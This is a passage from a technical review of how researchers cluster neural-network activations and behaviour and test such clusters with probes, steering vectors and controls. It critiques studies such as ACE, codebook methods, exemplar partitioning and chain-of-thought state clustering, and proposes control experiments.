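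In this example, the model uses the difference between the classes and ignores the 400 clusters. A stronger control would be to randomly draw as many sentences with the same predicted class as the cluster contains, and subtract their mean. In the example, this would change as many predictions as subtracting the cluster's centroid. If the same happened in RoBERTa, the experiment would show only that the model uses a direction that separates positive from negative reviews, which is already accepted. If subtracting the mean of random same-class sentences changed far fewer predictions, there would be stronger evidence that the selected cluster is the reason for the prediction.

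The example does not represent every task. When the model had to choose among three answers about whether one sentence follows from another, subtracting the centroid changed only 8.83% of predictions, compared with 0.55% for random vectors. Yu and colleagues suspect that the information relevant to this task is spread over several clusters.

### Concepts in images

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) had already introduced a similar pipeline, ACE, for image classifiers. According to *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025), ACE divides images into small segments, computes a network's activations for each segment, and clusters these activations into a preset number of groups. A cluster might contain patches of fur, for example.

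The next step is to train a linear classifier, as in an older method called TCAV, to separate the activations of a concept's examples from those of random counterexamples. TCAV relies on a person to collect the concept's examples, but ACE takes them from a cluster. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's border is the concept vector. TCAV then measures whether a small step along this vector raises the network's score for a class, such as "rabbit".

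The classifier's accuracy again depends little on whether the cluster is a real group. If a cluster contains 4% of a continuous cloud, with no gap around it, and a flat boundary can separate it from the rest, the classifier can correctly label every member and 96% of counterexamples drawn from the whole cloud. The average of these two accuracies is 98%. A low score would be informative, because it would mean that the concept vector describes the cluster badly.

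ACE mainly aims to establish the use claim, and its evidence comes from the class score's sensitivity to movement along a direction, not from the classifier. A network can have this sensitivity whether the activations form separate groups along the direction or a continuum. Bhusal and colleagues also object that methods like ACE form concepts from activations alone and ignore how the rest of the network uses them.

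The paper that introduced FACE tested two successors of ACE, ICE and CRAFT, which describe each activation as a sum of a few concept vectors instead of assigning it to one cluster. The test rebuilt the activations of correctly classified images from these concepts and passed the rebuilt activations to the rest of the image classifier. With CRAFT's concepts, only 40% of the train images kept the correct label. FACE adds a penalty for changes in the network's predictions, and with its concepts every image kept its label. The penalty trains FACE to produce this result, but the test is still useful. A researcher could apply it to clusters by replacing each activation with its cluster's centroid. Changed labels would show that the clusters leave out something the network uses, but unchanged labels would be less informative, because with enough clusters every centroid is close to its members, even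 if the data are continuous.

### A learned list of concepts

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the hierarchical clustering with a codebook, a list of 400 learned vectors. An encoder slightly adjusts an activation from a lower layer, such as layer 8 of RoBERTa. A second component replaces the adjusted activation with the nearest codebook vector, from which a decoder is trained to reconstruct the activation in a higher layer, such as layer 12. During training, the second component instead chooses randomly among the five nearest codebook vectors, with closer ones more likely to be chosen. Each codebook vector follows the running average of the activations assigned to it.

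Assigning each encoder output to its nearest codebook vector is close to k-means, which also supplies the starting codebook in the main experiments. This assignment divides the encoder's output space into Voronoi cells, so a classifier could learn the labels even if there were no gaps between the clusters. Good reconstruction does not show that the concepts are separate either, because the decoder also receives the original activations before codebook vectors replace them.

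Garg and colleagues do not use accuracy on codebook labels as evidence. They train a probe on something else, the sentiment, toxicity or topic of a text, and measure how its accuracy changes when they remove a concept. For a sentence vector x and codebook vector c, the altered vector is

x′ = x − (x·c / ‖c‖²) c

which has no component left in the direction of c. For film reviews in RoBERTa, the probe's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 5.9%.

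The probe now gives the wrong answer almost every time, whereas guessing between two classes would get about 50%. Reversing its answers would give 94% accuracy, higher than before the removal. This is possible because each sentence loses a different direction, and the choice of direction itself contains information about the sentiment. The intervention has therefore moved the vectors to the wrong side of the probe's decision boundary without erasing the sentiment from them, so the size of the drop in accuracy is a poor measure of how much information the concept contained.

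Garg and colleagues' controls are better than LACOAT's. In the same setting, accuracy was 81.9% after removing a random direction and 62.0% after removing other codebook vectors that were in use elsewhere. Removing the selected vector did more damage than removing these other vectors in eight of nine combinations of model and data set, so its effect is usually specific to some degree. But Garg and colleagues favored distant vectors when sampling the others and did not match them on predicted class, so another vector from the same class might have done as much damage.

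A fall in the probe's accuracy shows that the probe relied on a direction, but not that the model uses it, because Garg and colleagues trained the probe themselves on the sentence vectors. LACOAT's intervention at least measured the model's own predictions.

They also compared the codebook method with a version of LACOAT's clustering. Fourteen people saw only a word cloud for each of 19 film reviews and guessed whether the model had called the review positive or negative. They were right 78% of the time with the codebook and 54% with the clusters, which is barely better than guessing. In the LACOAT study, annotators who already knew the prediction found the clusters helpful in 44 of 50 cases. The two results do not contradict each other, because the later study used a lower layer and few reviews. However, guessing the prediction is a harder and more informative test than judging whether clusters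 are helpful once the prediction is known.

The number 400 is again a practical choice. When Garg and colleagues varied the codebook from 50 to 1,200 vectors for film reviews in RoBERTa, the probe's accuracy after the removal stayed between 6% and 12%. The effective number of vectors in use rose from 30 to 185 without levelling off, so neither result indicates a true number of concepts.

### Letting a threshold set k

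Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, sets a distance threshold instead of choosing k directly. The method first subtracts a fixed centre from every activation and scales the result to length 1. The first activation becomes an exemplar, the representative of a region. Each later activation joins the region of the nearest exemplar if it lies within the threshold, and otherwise becomes a new exemplar. The process stops when a whole batch, typically 16,384 activations, produces no new regions.

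The threshold largely determines how many regions there are. Rumbelow sets it as a percentile of the distances between sampled activations. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the tenth percentile gave 203 regions and the first percentile gave 20,295. A lower threshold also produces more regions in data with no groups. For example, if points are spread evenly over an interval of length 10, a threshold of 1 produces between 5 and 10 exemplars, depending on the order of the points, and a threshold of 0.5 produces between 10 and 20.

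Rumbelow accurately presents the count as a property of the data at a chosen threshold, and also suggests that it may measure how many distinct regions a model uses for a subject. With one threshold for all subjects, layer 12 had 73 regions for chat, 62 for mathematics and 42 for computer code. But a continuous cloud of activations also needs more regions when it is more spread out, so the counts may reflect how varied the activations are rather than how many separate groups they form.

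She tested whether the same regions appear when the activations arrive in a different order. For each of three thresholds, she built five partitions from the same data in different orders and matched their regions by the cosine similarity of their means, which is 1 when two means point in the same direction. A score based on a region's size and the agreement among its members predicted which regions would recur. The similarity averaged 0.80 to 0.83 for the fifth of regions with the highest scores and 0.59 to 0.62 for the fifth with the lowest.

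This is a practical way to discard unreliable regions, but it does not show that there are gaps around the remaining ones. Larger groups have less noisy means even when activations form a continuum, and group size alone predicted recurrence almost as well as the full score. Rumbelow herself notes that the borders between regions are arbitrary where activations are evenly dense.

The method's probes work in the opposite direction from ConceptMapper. For each text, Rumbelow records the share of its words, or pieces of words, that fall into each region. A linear probe uses these shares to predict labels from a separate benchmark, such as a profession, a news topic or a programming language. The probe reached 82% of the accuracy of a probe on the full activations with 203 regions, and 90.5% with 20,295 regions. These figures measure how much useful information the partition preserves. A finer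 partition preserves more, whether or not its borders follow gaps in the activations, so the natural comparison is a partition built around the same number of randomly chosen activations.

A classifier trained to predict the regions themselves could succeed even if the activations formed no groups, because the nearest-exemplar rule, like the k-means rule, is linear in the centred activations.

Another benchmark tested how well texts that contain a named concept could be told apart from texts that do not. For each of 500 concepts, Rumbelow used labelled examples to choose the best region, and she scored each text by its similarity to that region's mean. In a random pair of texts, one with the concept and one without, the text with the concept scored higher 93.7% of the time on average, compared with 94.6% for supervised probes. The result supports the means as useful directions, but it does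 not test the regions' borders, because the scores did not depend on whether a text's activations fell inside the region.

Her best evidence for separate groups comes from 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless requests. In the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, up to 99% of the harmful requests fell into regions that contained no harmless ones. In the original model, the figure never exceeded 23%. Having more regions makes this separation easier, but the trained model still had a higher figure when the numbers of regions were similar (54% with 57 regions, against 23% with 49 in the original model). When the requests were clustered by their words alone, the figure reached only 27%. LACOAT's agreement with task labels had no control for the number of clusters.

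These comparisons support a division between harmful and harmless requests, but not any particular number of groups within each. Harmful requests occupied 37 regions in Gemma and 91 in Llama, a model from Meta, although the two partitions had almost the same total size. Rumbelow concludes that Llama distinguishes more finely among harmful requests, but its activations for these requests may just be more spread out relative to the threshold.

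A partition puts each activation into exactly one region, but a network may represent several properties at once. Rumbelow gives the example of colour words whose activations combine a colour, a language and a grammatical role. With ten colours, two languages and three roles, a fine partition needs 60 regions, none of which represents language alone. A coarse partition might recover the ten colours but would miss the other two properties. If activations combine properties this way, no single value of k gives the number of concepts, even when every region is pure and a classifier predicts every region perfectly.

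## Probes trained to predict clusters of behaviour

A researcher can cluster a network's behaviour instead of its activations. Suppose a language model gets 2,000 arithmetic problems wrong. The researcher turns each wrong answer into a vector with a separate text-embedding model, clusters the vectors into four "error types", and trains a probe to predict the error type from the language model's activations. The clustering didn't use the activations, so they provide independent evidence about the same mistakes, and the probe could fail to predict the error types.

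Because the labels come from behaviour, the probe's accuracy is more informative than it was for LACOAT, whose classifier took as input the same activations that had produced its labels. The null hypothesis of a permutation test is that the labels are unrelated to the activations. Here that could be true, so rejecting it shows that the activations contain information about the behaviour. It does not show that the errors fall into four kinds, or into distinct kinds at all.

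How independent the two views are depends on when the researcher records the activations. If the model has already written its answer, the activations and the cluster labels both come from the same text, and the probe may only be detecting words. For example, if one error type consists of answers with a missing minus sign, the probe can predict it by detecting whether the sign is there. Recording the activations at the end of the question, before the answer begins, removes this shortcut, but the question can still influence both the activations and the labels. If long division produces mostly one type of error, a probe that detects long division will predict that type well.

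### Cutting a continuous score in two

Even with fully independent views, the clusters may only divide a continuum. Suppose a model's responses differ only in how cautious they are, their caution scores follow a bell curve, and a clustering algorithm cuts the curve at its median. A probe estimates the score from the activations and predicts the upper cluster whenever its estimate is above the median estimate. If the score and the estimate are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, the probe's accuracy is

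1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The formula has a geometric explanation. If the score and the estimate are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, each response is a point in a round Gaussian cloud in the plane, with the score measured along one direction and the estimate along another. The angle θ between these directions satisfies cos θ = ρ. The score and the estimate each change sign across a line through the centre, and the two lines also cross at the angle θ. The probe is wrong for points in the two opposite wedges of angle θ between the lines, where the signs differ. Because the cloud is round, these wedges contain a share 2θ/2π of the points, so the accuracy is 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which equals the expression above.

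A correlation of 0.5 gives an accuracy of 66.7%, 0.9 gives 85.6% and 0.99 gives 95.5%, all without any groups.

Accuracy is still better evidence here than in the circular pipeline. A probe's estimate would need a correlation of about 0.9995 with the score to reach 99% accuracy on this continuum. If a probe does reach 99%, then probably either few responses lie near the cut or the activations determine the score almost exactly. The second is realistic when the score reflects something simple, such as the length of a response.

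A more typical accuracy cannot distinguish a continuum from overlapping groups. If two kinds of response are equally common and the probe's estimates for them form bell curves about 2.1 standard deviations apart, the accuracy is again 85.6%. The correlation between estimate and score within each cluster can differ between the two cases. On the continuum with ρ = 0.9, it is still 0.78 among responses in the upper half, whereas it would be zero if the responses were of two uniform kinds. But real kinds can also vary in degree, so a correlation within clusters does not rule them out.

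### Kidney tumours

Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026) used a similar design on 211 kidney tumours in *CPTAC Consensus Subtypes Add No Incremental Prognostic Value Beyond Stage and Grade*. They trained classifiers on the tumours' protein levels to predict "consensus" subtypes, which an earlier project had derived from several kinds of data, including proteins. Because they considered this partly circular, they also predicted three subtypes defined only from methylation, a chemical modification of DNA.

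They measured performance with the macro AUROC, which averages the AUROCs of the three subtypes. A subtype's AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a random tumour of that subtype a higher score than a random tumour of another subtype. The macro AUROC was 0.901 for the consensus subtypes and 0.905 for the methylation subtypes. When they shuffled the consensus labels, it fell to 0.490, close to the chance level of 0.5. Proteins therefore contain information about the methylation subtypes, and a score of about 0.9 can arise without circularity.

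A continuum could produce the same score. If a single bell curve is cut into equal thirds and a classifier's estimate correlates at 0.9 with the underlying value, the AUROC is about 0.94 for each outer third and 0.82 for the middle one, or about 0.90 on average. The middle third is harder to identify because it borders both others. The three methylation subtypes scored 0.939, 0.851 and 0.924. They may still be distinct groups, since real groups could also differ in how easy they are to recognise, but the macro AUROC cannot show whether they are.

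One of two stronger claims the study tested about the consensus subtypes was that metabolic enzymes are especially important for telling them apart, because kidney cancer changes metabolism so strongly. A set of 139 metabolic enzymes scored 0.867, but random sets of 139 proteins averaged 0.874. Similarly, when a chosen set of neurons predicts a cluster well, many other sets may do equally well.

The other claim was that the subtypes help to predict survival. In 518 patients from another cohort, adding tumour grade improved a model that already contained age and stage (p = 0.001), but then adding the predicted subtypes did not improve it further (p = 0.703). Yasar and colleagues note that a small effect remains possible. Even so, predicting the subtypes accurately did not show that they were clinically useful.

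### Emotions

Labels can be predictable without matching any clusters in the data. In *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization*, Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to predict labels that came from people rather than from a clustering algorithm, and clustered the same data separately.

In the first data set, 16 people had their brains scanned while they imagined scenarios that the experimenters had labelled as happy, sad or frightening. A neural network predicted the label from brain activity with 46.06% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A Gaussian mixture model, with the number of clusters chosen by the Bayesian information criterion, found one cluster in eight people, two clusters in six people and three clusters in two people. The clusters mixed all three emotions, even though the model allowed the proportions of the clusters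 to differ between emotions.

The other data sets gave similar results. Classifiers predicted people's own emotion words from heart measurements better than chance, but the clusters in those measurements did not match the words. For 908 film clips, a classifier used ratings such as pleasantness and safety to predict which of nine emotion words viewers had chosen most often. Its accuracy was 47.04%, compared with 11.1% for guessing, but the ratings formed only three clusters, each containing several emotions.

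Azari and colleagues leave two explanations open. The emotion categories may be real but produce signals too weak for a clustering method to find among other differences. Alternatively, a word such as "fear" may cover varied states that have just enough in common for a classifier to detect. They tested the brain-scan method on artificial data with clear categories, and it found the categories even at noise levels well above those typical of brain-scan studies. This makes a simple failure of the method less likely, but real categories could take a form that the artificial data did not imitate.

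A probe can detect a small difference between labelled groups even when most of the variation in the data is unrelated to the labels. Above-chance accuracy is therefore weak evidence of which clusters an unsupervised method would find, or whether it would find any.

### States in a chain of reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. A long chain is much easier to describe if its steps fall into a few recurring types. In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) propose five such types, which they call latent states. They do not train a probe. Their states are meant to describe written reasoning but come from the model's activations, not its output, so the study lacks the independent views described above.

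The method splits the text at markers such as "Step 1:" and takes the last layer's activation for each token (a word or part of a word), reduced to 128 numbers. For step t, these vectors form the rows of a matrix X_t. The method then adds up a summary matrix over all steps so far:

G_t = G_{t−1} + X_tᵀX_t

The embedding of step t consists of the 64 largest eigenvalues of G_t, which measure how much the token vectors extend in each of their main directions. Finally, k-means sorts all the embeddings into five clusters. The paper gives no reason for choosing five.

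Because G_t is a running total, the embedding depends heavily on how much text the model has written. For any direction v, the new term contributes ‖X_t v‖², which is never negative, so no eigenvalue can fall from one step to the next. If tokens were statistically similar throughout the chain, G_t would be roughly a fixed matrix multiplied by the number of tokens so far. The embeddings would then lie along a line, ordered by token count, and k-means would cut that line into five consecutive stretches even if the reasoning had no distinct stages.

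The published positions fit this explanation. The table gives each state's average step number for a small Llama model, sorted from earliest to latest. The paper reports averages for both real and simulated chains.

| Questions | Listed as real | Listed as simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Social situations | 1.16, 1.58, 2.14, 3.09, 6.47 | 1.16, 1.99, 2.98, 3.59, 3.88 |
| Commonsense | 1.18, 1.65, 2.07, 3.06, 6.46 | 1.16, 2.08, 3.11, 3.62, 3.95 |
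| School arithmetic | 1.17, 1.56, 2.06, 3.15, 6.50 | 1.19, 1.69, 2.44, 3.10, 3.12 |

The two sets may be swapped in the caption. The simulated chains had ten steps, and a chain that entered its final state at step 3 and stayed there would give that state an average position of 6.5. But the states are in the same order in both sets, and under either reading, their positions for social questions are nearly identical to those for commonsense questions.

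Yu and colleagues' evidence for the states includes t-SNE plots, which place points in a plane so that close neighbours stay close. The plots show five coloured regions with little overlap, but the colours are the k-means labels. Because k-means gives most neighbouring points the same label, a continuous cloud cut into five cells would also appear as five coloured regions. Empty space between the regions would be stronger evidence, but t-SNE can create gaps that the original data do not have. Colouring the same points by step number or token count would show whether the states capture anything beyond position in the sequence.

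The second kind of evidence is the meaning of the states, which the researchers assigned by reading the steps in each cluster and summarising their role. For social questions, they say that most chains go from scenario description through option evaluation to answer synthesis. However, in their table, answer synthesis is third of the five states and scenario description is fourth. Some names also fit their descriptions poorly. For instance, the researchers describe the state called "Detailed Option Evaluation" as integrating the steps into a clear conclusion. Even accurate names would not show whether the states reflect a step's function or its position, because a model usually sets out a problem at the start and draws a conclusion at the end.

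The third kind of evidence comes from a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Its transition probabilities came from the observed sequences, and the simulated chains visited the states in much the same order as the real ones. The rank correlation between simulated and real positions was 1 in seven of nine combinations of model and data set, and 0.7 in the other two. The paper gives p = 0.001 for the perfect correlations, but five states have only 120 possible orders, so an exact test cannot give a p-value below 1/120, or about 0.008. More importantly, states that divide a growing quantity into stretches will follow one another in order, so the chain can reproduce that order even if the states are not stages of reasoning.

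Models represent their position in a reasoning chain. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) trained linear probes to recognise individual step numbers from activations, and the probes still worked on text in other formats, including text without step markers. To show that clusters of steps reflect function, researchers therefore have to compare steps at the same position and with similar amounts of preceding text.

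### Predicting wrong answers

*How Hard Does It Think?* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same embedding with seven clusters instead of five, again without giving a reason. It then tests whether a chain's internal features predict that its final answer is wrong. An answer key determines which answers are wrong, so this test is not circular.

A logistic regression predicts which answers are wrong from 13 features of each chain. Seven are statistics of "reasoning energy", which measures how much the relations between a step's tokens change from layer to layer. Five are statistics about the states, such as how often the chain returns to an earlier one, and the last is the chain's token count. The evaluation metric is F1, which balances the share of wrong answers the regression catches against the share of its warnings that are correct.

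F1 is high for any method when most answers are wrong, which makes the scores on some data sets look strong. If a share p of the answers are wrong, flagging every answer as wrong gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). Phi-4-mini answered only 5.0% of one set of multi-step questions correctly, so flagging everything gives 0.974, the same as the full set of features achieved. On school arithmetic, flagging everything would give about 0.516 for Llama and 0.277 for Gemma, compared with 0.532 and 0.293 for the features.

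On yes-or-no questions that need several facts, token count alone did better than the full feature set for Llama (0.580 against 0.491) and about equally well for Gemma. Wei and colleagues suggest that length captures much of the available signal on these questions. The main results also do not separate the states' contribution from that of the energy statistics, so the small gains elsewhere are not evidence that there are seven kinds of step.

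### Steering with discovered categories

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour. They can test the use claim more directly with a steering vector than with a probe, but they still have to check whether the vector's effect depends on the categories they found.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied nine "thinking models", which had learned to write long chains of reasoning, and the base models they were made from. They averaged each thinking model's activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few learned features. They describe theirs as a clustering method because it had only 5 to 50 features. A language model read sentences that activated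 each feature and gave the feature a name.

Next, they looked for places where the thinking model and the base model predicted different next tokens, and categorised each place by the strongest feature in the thinking model's activation. They trained one steering vector per category to push the base model towards the thinking model's token. In the final hybrid, the base model generates the text, steered by the category's vector where the two models disagree.

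Here the labels and the classifier are the same calculation, because the autoencoder that defines the categories also determines which one applies. Each feature's strength before the cut-off is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. Picking the strongest feature is therefore a linear rule, as in k-means, and a separate probe could easily learn the labels. The researchers do not offer a probe's accuracy on these labels as evidence.

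They do show that the features are stable. When they retrained one autoencoder with five random seeds, they matched an average of 93.3% of its features between runs. As with k-means, the results can be this stable even if the data has no gaps. The number of categories is less certain. Their quality score, based on language-model judgements, kept rising as they added categories. They saw the rise slow at 10 to 20 categories, but used between 5 and 15 because it slowed earlier for some models.

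The steering results are more informative. The hybrid recovered about 76% of the performance gap between the base model and the thinking model when the thinking model was trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it was trained to imitate another model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. Both groups of models went through the same procedure, so the difference between them does not depend on the categories being discrete.

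Recovering 76% of the gap does not by itself show that the named categories matter, either. The vectors were trained to imitate the thinking model's next token, and vectors trained on an arbitrary division of the same activations might also learn useful corrections for each region. If they recovered as much of the gap, the result would support steering by region, but not the particular list of reasoning mechanisms.

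In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the activations at the end of each reasoning step. GPT-5 then labelled each step from its text as reflection (checking earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other. Because the labels come from the text and not the activations, their relation to the features is informative.

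The researchers plotted the features most active for each label, and those for reflection and backtracking lay close together in small regions of the plot. But they had selected the features for responding to the same kind of sentence, so the features may well point in similar directions even if reflection is a matter of degree. They also measured separation with silhouette scores but rescaled the scores across layers, so the values show which layers separate the behaviours best but not how large the separation is. Reflection and backtracking overlapped more with each other than with the other steps, which is weak support for treating them as two distinct kinds.

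Removing the average reflection direction from the activations made the model reflect less, and strengthening it made the model reflect more. This supports the claim that the model uses the direction. But a direction that raises or lowers the amount of reflection fits a continuous tendency at least as well as a separate category.

Researchers can study steering without claiming to have discovered categories of behaviour. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), GPT-4o marks chosen behaviours in the text, and each behaviour's vector is the difference between average activations. An annotator must be able to recognise each behaviour, but the method doesn't require there to be a true number of behaviours.

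### Strategies taken from the text

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) come closer to clustering outputs in *The CoT Encyclopedia*. They asked a language model to describe contrasts between reasoning strategies, such as top-down versus bottom-up, and collected 4,057 such contrasts. They used hierarchical clustering to reduce these to six dimensions, then had a language model assign every response to one side of each dimension.

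The clusters here group descriptions of strategies, not the responses. The two-way labels come from an instruction to choose a side, so even a response that is half top-down and half bottom-up gets one label or the other. A classifier that predicts these labels is therefore much like the probe on the median split. Human annotators found 92–97% of the method's results reasonable, but "more top-down than bottom-up" can reasonably describe a point on a continuum.

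The researchers trained classifiers that didn't use activations to predict the best strategy for each question, then told the model to follow that strategy. Accuracy on a set of difficult science questions rose from 72.7% to 81.0%. However, they tried new strategies only on questions the model had first answered wrongly and kept its correct answers, so accuracy could hardly fall. Their comparison with randomly chosen strategies is therefore the useful one. Doing better than random strategies would show that the labels help to choose a prompt, but a continuous score cut in two could help just as much.

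### Real groups with the wrong interpretation

Sometimes the groups are real and separate but do not represent what the researcher thinks they do. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) is an early demonstration. Other researchers had hoped to learn what a language model knows by searching its activations, without labels, for a split between true and false statements.

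Farquhar and colleagues randomly added either "banana" or "shed" to prompts about whether film reviews were positive or negative. Several unsupervised methods, including k-means with two clusters, tended to separate the prompts by the added word instead of by the correct answer. When the prompts included the opinion of an invented character, the methods could pick up that opinion instead. The models in these experiments are now old, but the problem does not depend on them, because a clustering algorithm has no information about which difference the researcher cares about and tends to find the most prominent one.

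Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, look for a similar mistake in research on reasoning. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which they treated as tests of deduction (deriving what must follow), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (finding the best explanation), and gave them to the model Qwen3-14B. They labelled each question with its benchmark's type of reasoning instead of using clustering. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 predicted these labels with 100% accuracy.

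The activations also formed three clearly separated groups in a two-dimensional plot. A clustering algorithm would probably have found them, and the claims that clusters exist and that there are three might both have been correct. But the deductive questions all came from one benchmark, the inductive questions from another and the abductive questions from a third, so the groups could reflect differences in subject, vocabulary or layout just as well as types of reasoning.

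To test this, Sahoo and colleagues used regression to remove the effects of format from the activations, and the probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to chance. They conclude that format entirely explains the separation. However, one of their three format variables was the source data set, which was identical to the label. Regressing on the source subtracts each group's mean from its members (very slightly less with the ridge regression they used), so the three groups end up with practically the same mean.

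When all the group means are equal and the groups are balanced, a logistic-regression probe cannot get a lower training error than it would by ignoring the activations. The drop to chance was therefore guaranteed, even if the model represented the three types of reasoning perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal and suggest removing only the number of answer options and the response length, but they leave that for later work.

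A probe for the source data set also reached 100%, but the source labels and the reasoning-type labels are identical apart from their names. The abductive questions had two answer options and the others had four, so a classifier given only the number of options could label all the abductive questions and half of the rest correctly, for 66.7%. The paper reports 33.3%, which looks like an error. When the researchers kept only the two benchmarks with four options, the probe was still almost perfect, so the number of options cannot explain all of the separation. Subject, vocabulary and type of reasoning remain possible explanations.

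They also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. With several hundred answers, this difference is about five standard errors, so the match is weak but clearly above chance. They take it to mean, though, that the model reasons in largely the same way throughout. The comparison also measured similarity using the model's own activations, which may miss differences a reader would notice.

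Finally, they steered the model from one type towards another on questions it had answered wrongly. Steering corrected 40.0% of the answers, while random directions corrected 31.7% on average, and five of the 20 random directions did at least as well (p = 0.286). With at most 15 questions, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

Together, these results show that the usual design cannot separate reasoning from format, but not that format explains everything. Sahoo and colleagues propose a better design, in which all types of reasoning share the same layout, number of options and vocabulary. If a probe still separated the types under those conditions, differences in format could not explain the separation.

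## Controls for cluster-based claims about neural networks

A control repeats an analysis after replacing one part of it with something that lacks the claimed structure. If the result hardly changes, it was weak evidence for that structure. A researcher who clusters a network's activations can replace the labels, the cluster centres, the activations or the network itself, and each replacement tests a different claim. Some of these controls are established practice, while others are still proposals.

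| Control | Question it answers | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label for each word | Could this probe learn almost any labels? | Prediction | Established |
| Random cluster centres | Are the cluster labels easier to learn than labels from arbitrary cells? | Existence | Proposal |
| Gaussian data in place of activations | Are the clusters better separated than pieces of a single cloud? | Existence, number | Established for clustering; adding the probe is a proposal |
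| Untrained network | Did training produce the structure? | Existence of learned groups | Established |
| Independent view or outside labels | Are the clusters related to anything beyond the clustered data? | Existence, in part | Established |
| Interventions with random directions | Does this direction affect the output more than others? | Use | Established |
| Interventions with arbitrary groups | Does the output depend on this particular cluster? | Use | Proposal |

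### Random labels for words

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's accuracy reflects the activations or the probe's ability to learn a task. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also built a control task in which each word is randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and keeps it in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's tag, so it can do no better than chance on words missing from the training data.

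Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on control labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The second probe can memorise almost any labels, so its high accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

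Control tasks are a standard part of probing research. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a section on them. The method also has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a look-up table, which learns no parameters, can solve the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes used activations from a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the activations, as well as on its capacity to memorise.

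Random word labels are too weak a control for cluster labels. Words with the same random label are scattered across the activation space, whereas each k-means cluster occupies one connected cell with flat borders. A linear probe will therefore predict cluster labels more easily than random ones, even if the activations form no groups.

Suppose 10,000 words lie in one round Gaussian cloud with 768 dimensions, and every occurrence of a word has the same vector. K-means with k = 2 cuts the cloud with a flat border, so a linear probe can label every word correctly. If a coin toss decides each word's label instead, a linear probe fitted by least squares has an accuracy of about

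Φ(√(h/(1 − h)))

where h is the number of dimensions divided by the number of words, and Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t. Here h is 0.077 and the accuracy is 61%. Selectivity is then 39 points, higher than any of the figures above, although the cloud contains no groups.

### Random cells

A closer comparison keeps the shape of the cluster labels and changes only where the borders run. It has four steps:

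1. Run k-means on the training activations, train the probe on the cluster labels, and record its held-out accuracy.
2. Draw k training activations at random and use them as centres. Label every activation by its nearest centre.
3. Train the same probe, with the same settings and number of examples, on these random-cell labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 100, and compare the real accuracy with the whole range of control accuracies.

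Random centres can produce cells of very unequal size, and a probe can then score well by always predicting the largest cell. The comparison should therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the per-label accuracies.

For example, the real clusters might score 97% while the random cells average 96%. If 12 of the 100 random sets score at least 97%, the p-value is (1 + 12)/(1 + 100), or about 0.13. Because the arbitrary borders in those 12 sets are as easy to learn as the real ones, the 97% is not evidence of gaps between the clusters.

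If none of the random sets reach 97%, the p-value is about 0.01, and the one-point difference is probably not due to chance. But it may not come from gaps in the data either. Suppose the data are a single Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 1 along each of 100 others. K-means with k = 2 cuts the cloud across the long axis, where the points are spread out. The border between two random centres usually runs in some other direction, through more densely packed points. If the probe misplaces each border by 0.1, it scores 98.7% on the k-means labels and about 97.3% on the random cells. The k-means clusters have a 1.4-point advantage even though the data have no groups. In a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 along every axis, the same error reverses the advantage, giving 96.0% for the k-means labels and 96.7% for the random cells.

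A small difference does not rule out groups either. When random cells score 96%, real clusters can score at most four points higher. Some sets of random cells may also reproduce the real groups. With two equal, widely separated groups, the two random centres fall in different groups half the time, and the border between their cells then usually lies in the gap between the groups.

Training on fewer examples makes the comparison more sensitive. If the groups are compact and far apart, a probe can learn to separate them with about one example per group, but it needs many more to learn a border through a dense region. Researchers could therefore compare the probe's accuracy after training on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples. Hewitt and Liang found that using less training data also made their part-of-speech probes more selective.

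### Gaussian activations

Another control replaces the activations with data that certainly form a single cloud. The researcher estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the real activations and generates the same number of artificial ones as

x = μ + Lz

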